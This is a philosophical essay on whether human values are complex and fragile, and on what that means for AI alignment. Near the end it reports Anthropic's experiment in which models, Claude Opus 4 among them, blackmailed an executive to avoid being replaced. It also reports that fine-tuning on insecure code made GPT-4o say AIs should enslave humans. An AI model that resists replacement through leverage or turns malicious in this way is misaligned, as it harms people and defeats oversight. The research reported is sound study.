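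He also thinks that new situations raise questions the examples can't answer. Doctors kept Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, alive with a feeding tube until 2005, while her family fought in court over whether to remove it. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't help a machine decide whether removing the tube was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition. This is right, but people who knew all about the case also disagreed. Their disagreement may show that human values don't yet settle some questions, rather than that they contain a complicated answer.

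Even a perfect detector of smiles would not be enough, because a smile is only a sign of what Hibbard wanted. A powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles, whereas a weak one could get smiles only by pleasing them. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that counted as agreement.

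His argument is strong against trusting a small set of examples, but weaker against learning in general. A finite set of pictures never determines what a cat is either. Arbital says that describing worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats, which it calls impossible. Yet programs have learned to recognise cats from examples, so values could have a very long description and still be possible to learn.

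### A description and a pointer

The short phrase "whatever humans would want on reflection" doesn't refute the complexity thesis, because it points to human values without describing them. In the same way, "the contents of the nurse's diary" picks out 300 pages in six words, but someone without the diary can't learn from the phrase what those pages contain. "Whatever humans would want on reflection" may still be a correct account of what is good for us, if a preference theory like Railton's is right.

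The difference is one of conditional complexity. A program with no access to humans would have to contain everything relevant about them to rank outcomes as they do, while one that could examine people might need only instructions for working out what they value. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to "non-meta" solutions, which state directly what to aim for. Yudkowsky had already proposed a pointer to human values in 2004. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

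Any theory that makes value depend on preference can be stated briefly in this way, however many things people want. Hedonism is meant as a description, because it is a theory of which thing is good, namely pleasure.

The pointer may also be longer than it looks. "Want" and "reflection" are familiar words, but Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a person's wants can't be separated from their mistakes using only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Arbital concedes that nobody knows a simple rule that takes in observations of people and returns their true values. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, also thinks our values are too complex to program by hand, but finds a puzzle in having machines learn them, because a system that judged one final value against another would seem to need a further standard to judge by.

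Reflection might make human values simpler. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still want ice cream regularly. Sidgwick expected reflection to simplify values much further. He thought that, on calm reflection, people could justify knowledge and freedom only by their contribution to happiness. If everyone came to agree with him, the complexity thesis would be true of what people value now but could be false of what they would value after reflection. That would be a serious problem for the thesis if idealised preferences determine what is good.

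In the online discussion *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, one participant argues that the values people reach on reflection may depend on where they start. Someone who began by protecting their values against simplification could end up with very different values from someone who began by looking for things to discard. In that case, "what people would want on reflection" wouldn't pick out a single set of values. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can establish the thesis definitely without first settling the metaethical question of what standard counts as correct.

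### How long the description could be

Yudkowsky's evolutionary story implies that human values can't be unlimited, because the part that people inherit has to fit in their genes. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \div 8 = 775 \text{ million bytes}$$

The human genome holds at most about 775 megabytes, roughly the capacity of a compact disc. The part that shapes values must be much smaller, since much of the genome is repetitive and it also contains the instructions for building a liver and an immune system.

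Learning adds to the information in the genes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. Together, one person's genes and memories come to about 900 megabytes. This is only a rough limit, because Landauer estimated what people can show they remember, which may miss gradual changes in taste. Genes also do nothing without a cell to read them, so a complete description would need some chemistry as well.

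The patternless ranking of a million outcomes takes only 2.3 megabytes, so hundreds of such rankings would fit within the 900-megabyte limit. The limit shows that human values are not inexhaustible, but it is not evidence that they are complex, because nearly all of that information might have nothing to do with value.

The dispute is partly about what to call short, and there is a lot of room between the extremes. According to Arbital, Frankena's list won't fit into one page of Python code. At about 3,000 characters a page, 900 megabytes is about 300,000 pages. If someone wrote a fifty-page program that ranked outcomes as people do, Yudkowsky could say that he had been right to reject one-line formulas, but many moral philosophers would be astonished that it took only fifty pages.

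### Values that follow from other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks that values are much more orderly than the thesis suggests. His paper *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) begins with the observation that people can predict the values of near strangers. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from the cousin's probable interest in staying healthy, without having seen how the cousin reacts to scorpions.

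He therefore calculates the value of an outcome from the other outcomes it makes more or less likely:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here V(*o*) is how much a person values the outcome *o*, *r*(*o*) is the part they value for its own sake, and the *x*'s are outcomes that *o* affects. The impact of *o* on one of them is the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it:

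$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {} & [V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)] \\ & - [V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)]\end{aligned}$$

In this formula, ¬*x* means that *x* doesn't happen, and P(*x* | *o*) is the probability the person gives to *x* if *o* happens.

De Font-Reaulx's own example is vaccination against flu. With invented numbers, suppose the nurse values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Then

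$$\text{Impact} = (-100 \times 0.05) - (-100 \times 0.20) = -5 + 20 = 15$$

If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, *r* is 0 and the vaccination is worth 15 to her. If she hates needles, *r* might be −2, which would make the total 13. If she were already immune, the vaccination would not change her risk, so its impact would be 0.

The sum should include only direct effects. Suppose the flu would certainly make the nurse miss a wedding, which accounts for 40 of the 100 points. Listing the wedding separately would add another 6 points to the vaccination for a harm that the −100 already includes.

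This structure lets values be compressed a great deal. Someone who knew what the nurse values for its own sake, and what she believes about the world, could work out her attitude to a million outcomes she had never considered. The same reasoning covers disasters that have never happened, since those would harm things people already care about. De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex.

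That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula explains derived values and takes the basic ones as given. It includes *r*, but doesn't specify which outcomes have a value of their own, or how much. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes a similar distinction. The desire to survive explains a great many human actions, but people don't only want to survive, and their final values don't strictly reduce to one another. De Font-Reaulx himself says the evidence is against the simplest proposal for *r*, that it just measures pleasure and pain.

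He does undermine a common argument for complexity, though, which is that people want so many different things. His examples of what people value include burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of tigers and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. This list mixes ends with means, and the means may follow from a few ends and some facts. The number of things people want is therefore poor evidence for the thesis. Its defenders must count only the things people want for their own sake.

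The formula also depends on a person's beliefs, which can be false. If someone wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, the calculation correctly predicts that he values smoking. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should follow his actual preference and help him smoke, or follow his idealised preference, which is what he would want if he knew the facts.

### Language models that know what people value

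In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models, which learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing, had changed the debate. If you asked GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, whether an explosion that throws a woman's body out of a burning building counts as rescuing her, it would answer no. Barnett thought it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. GPT-4 therefore seemed to do fairly well at specifying human values, the difficulty of which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated as a central problem.

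Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand what people want. The difficulty was getting the machine to pursue it, and the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. Barnett answered that he hadn't claimed that human values were simple, or that an AI would automatically adopt them. He had argued that developers now had an explicit and easy way to score outcomes, which they could use as a target in training.

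Yudkowsky seems right that GPT-4 doesn't refute the complexity thesis. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, more than 2,500 times the limit for the genome, so it isn't a short description. The model also stores chemistry and French grammar, so the part that concerns values must be smaller, but nobody has extracted it. A very small program that judged outcomes as well as people do would be evidence against the thesis.

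Barnett seems right that the difference between learning such a description and writing one matters. Hibbard's plan failed in Yudkowsky's thought experiment because the machine learned the wrong category from a few labels. Language models learn from a vast record of people arguing about what is good, including philosophers' strange cases, and they usually classify cases as people would.

Later evidence supports him on this point. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare moral advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from a philosopher's ethics column in *The New York Times*. On average, they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But readers may have rewarded good prose, and the dilemmas were familiar ones. The thesis's boldest predictions concern unfamiliar outcomes, such as minds that people could design from scratch,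 where people have no settled judgement to compare with the model's.

A mind can know what people value without valuing it, like Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment that showed a similar gap between what language models say is right and what they do. The researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where the models could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the figure doesn't measure how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

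In January 2026 *Nature* published an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues had first reported the year before. They further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, which contained nothing else about ethics. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave human beings. The extra training presumably didn't erase what the model had learned about human values, but it made the model's conduct less consistent with them.

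The same result may also count slightly against the complexity thesis. Training the model to write bad code changed much of its other good behaviour too. If human values were a long list of unconnected items inside the model, only its code should have changed. Yudkowsky said he hadn't predicted this and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things had become entangled with one another in the model. Perhaps a few bits are enough to specify "be good" to a model that already understands people, but a full description of what that means would still be as long as everything the model knows about people.

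### Boredom

*Fragility of value* is the thesis that a future lacking even one part of what humans value could lose nearly all its worth. Fragility does not depend on complexity. A curry recipe with thirty ingredients may survive the loss of one, but a single wrong digit in a short telephone number connects you to the wrong person.

Yudkowsky's main example, from *Value is Fragile* (2009), is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Similarly, a mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, would build itself an experience machine. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness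 as the three most important things to keep, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission is fatal.

One objection is that any intelligent agent would develop boredom, whatever its goals, because an agent that never tries anything new misses better options. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient agent explores only as much as it needs to. Suppose an agent has a million evenings to fill and a thousand possible activities. If ten tries are enough to judge each activity, it will finish exploring after 10,000 evenings and can repeat the best one for the remaining 99%. A human would get bored long before the end, even if no other activity was better.

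In a discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a longer version of the 2011 paper, one commenter insists that efficient optimisers exhibit boredom while most of their options remain unexplored. Another asks whether that is like saying they experience hunger whenever they need to eat. The comparison is a good one, because an agent can do what a bored person does without caring about novelty, and it will stop exploring when there is nothing left to gain.

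The objection is stronger if the world keeps changing or if agents compete, because exploration then always remains useful, and agents that settle into a routine may lose to those that don't. Such a future could keep producing new science and technology. But the novelty would be in whatever helped the agents compete, and their experiences need not be new, just as a company can invent new machinery every year to make an identical product.

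Even if a mind without boredom would repeat itself forever, it doesn't follow that its future would be nearly worthless. Nobody in that future would feel bored. A hedonist would say a trillion repetitions of a wonderful experience are a trillion times as good as one. Yudkowsky thinks the repetitions add almost nothing, and many people will agree. But this is a judgement about value, and the mathematics of exploration can't support it.

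*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that a mind with complex values could also choose a simple, repetitive future. The nurse might weigh fifteen different goods, decide that one way of life combines them best, and want everyone to live that way, which could make the future very uniform.

### How different is slightly different

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, even after reflection, a future that one of them shapes with extreme effort and power will be worth little by the other's standard. He separates this from the question of whether the two would agree after enough reflection. People could start far apart and converge completely, or they could end up with a tiny difference that matters enormously.

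Whether he is right to take the claim seriously depends on what kind of difference counts as slight. Suppose the nurse values ten goods equally, and the total value is the sum of the square roots of the resources spent on each. With 100 units of resources, she would spend 10 on each good and get a total of 31.6. Another person shares her values but leaves out music. He spends 11.1 units on each of the other nine goods and produces 30.0 by her standard, which is 95% of her total. She loses only 5%, however hard he tries to get what he wants.

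The result is very different if the two agree about ordinary choices but disagree about extreme ones. A hedonist and a pluralist would both build hospitals and cure depression, because in the present world the same policies bring pleasure, friendship and understanding. If they could design minds from scratch, the hedonist might fill the universe with simple beings in permanent bliss, and the pluralist might see almost no value in them. Their values seemed similar only because neither could yet act on the difference. Carlsmith therefore thinks extreme optimisation makes the case for fragility much stronger. He also points out that the paperclip example is an unfair test of small errors, because wanting paperclips is very different from having human values.

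The claim would apply between people too. The nurse and her brother probably don't have identical values, even on reflection. If every small difference in values made a future nearly worthless, she should think that of a future he shaped, however kind and thoughtful he was. Few people would accept that about someone they love. Either human values converge much more than anyone has shown, or many small differences are harmless. Carlsmith leaves this open, and says nobody has carefully worked out when fragility holds.

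### Adding and multiplying

How much value a future loses when it lacks something depends on how its parts combine. Suppose its value depends on ten factors, such as freedom, friendship and the absence of suffering, each scored from 0 to 1. The scores might be added, with each factor supplying up to a tenth of the maximum total, or they might be multiplied.

| Scores | If the factors add | If they multiply |
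|---|---|---|
| Nine factors at 1, one at 0 | 90% | 0% |
| All ten at 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| All ten at 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |

If the ten factors multiply, a future that does well on all of them can still lose most of its value. Each factor has to score about 0.93 for the future to reach half the maximum value, and about 0.99 for it to reach 90%.

Some goods seem to multiply the value of others. If nobody is conscious, then love, beauty and discovery are probably worth nothing, however much of them there appears to be. Other goods seem only to add value. A world without music would be poorer, but its friendships would still be worth having. A plausible formula might therefore multiply consciousness by a sum of other goods, as one of Moore's organic unities might. A future would then lose all its value without consciousness, but only some of it if one of the other goods were missing. The number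 of multiplying factors matters a great deal, since three factors at 0.9 each leave 73% of the value, while ten leave 35%.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) favour the multiplying picture. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a future better than 99.99% of the possibilities. They argue that few futures would be mostly great unless people deliberately aimed for the best.

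Their test case is a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature flourishes, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this future could lose most of its potential value through a flaw its inhabitants might not notice. It might be far too small if a galaxy full of flourishing people would be billions of times better. Its people might own conscious digital beings whose lives are much worse than they could be. Or it might follow the wrong theory of well-being, for example by pursuing achievement and friendship when only pleasure matters, or the reverse.

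They also point out that followers of many moral views think the world is now in a catastrophe. Environmentalists cite the loss of species, religious believers cite the decline of faith, and socialists cite extreme inequality. These examples support the claim that many moral views are hard to satisfy, but they may exaggerate how common such views are, because people who are easily satisfied have less reason to form a movement. The views also contradict one another, so they can't all be right about what is missing.

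Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value makes their conclusion harder to accept than it first seems. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A guaranteed future has less than half the value of a near-best one only if a coin toss between the near-best future and early human extinction would be better than the guarantee. So if common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, it would be better to take that coin toss than to have the utopia for certain. Most people would surely refuse the bet. Even if they refuse out of caution, that raises the value of the guaranteed future, because on this definition a reason to prefer the safe option is a reason to give it a higher value.

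Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They can reply that the refusal is unreliable because people have no feeling for how much larger and better the best future could be. That is a fair point about billions of galaxies, but the case for fragility also relies on people's reactions to unfamiliar futures, such as a universe that repeats one perfect moment. Those reactions may be no more reliable.
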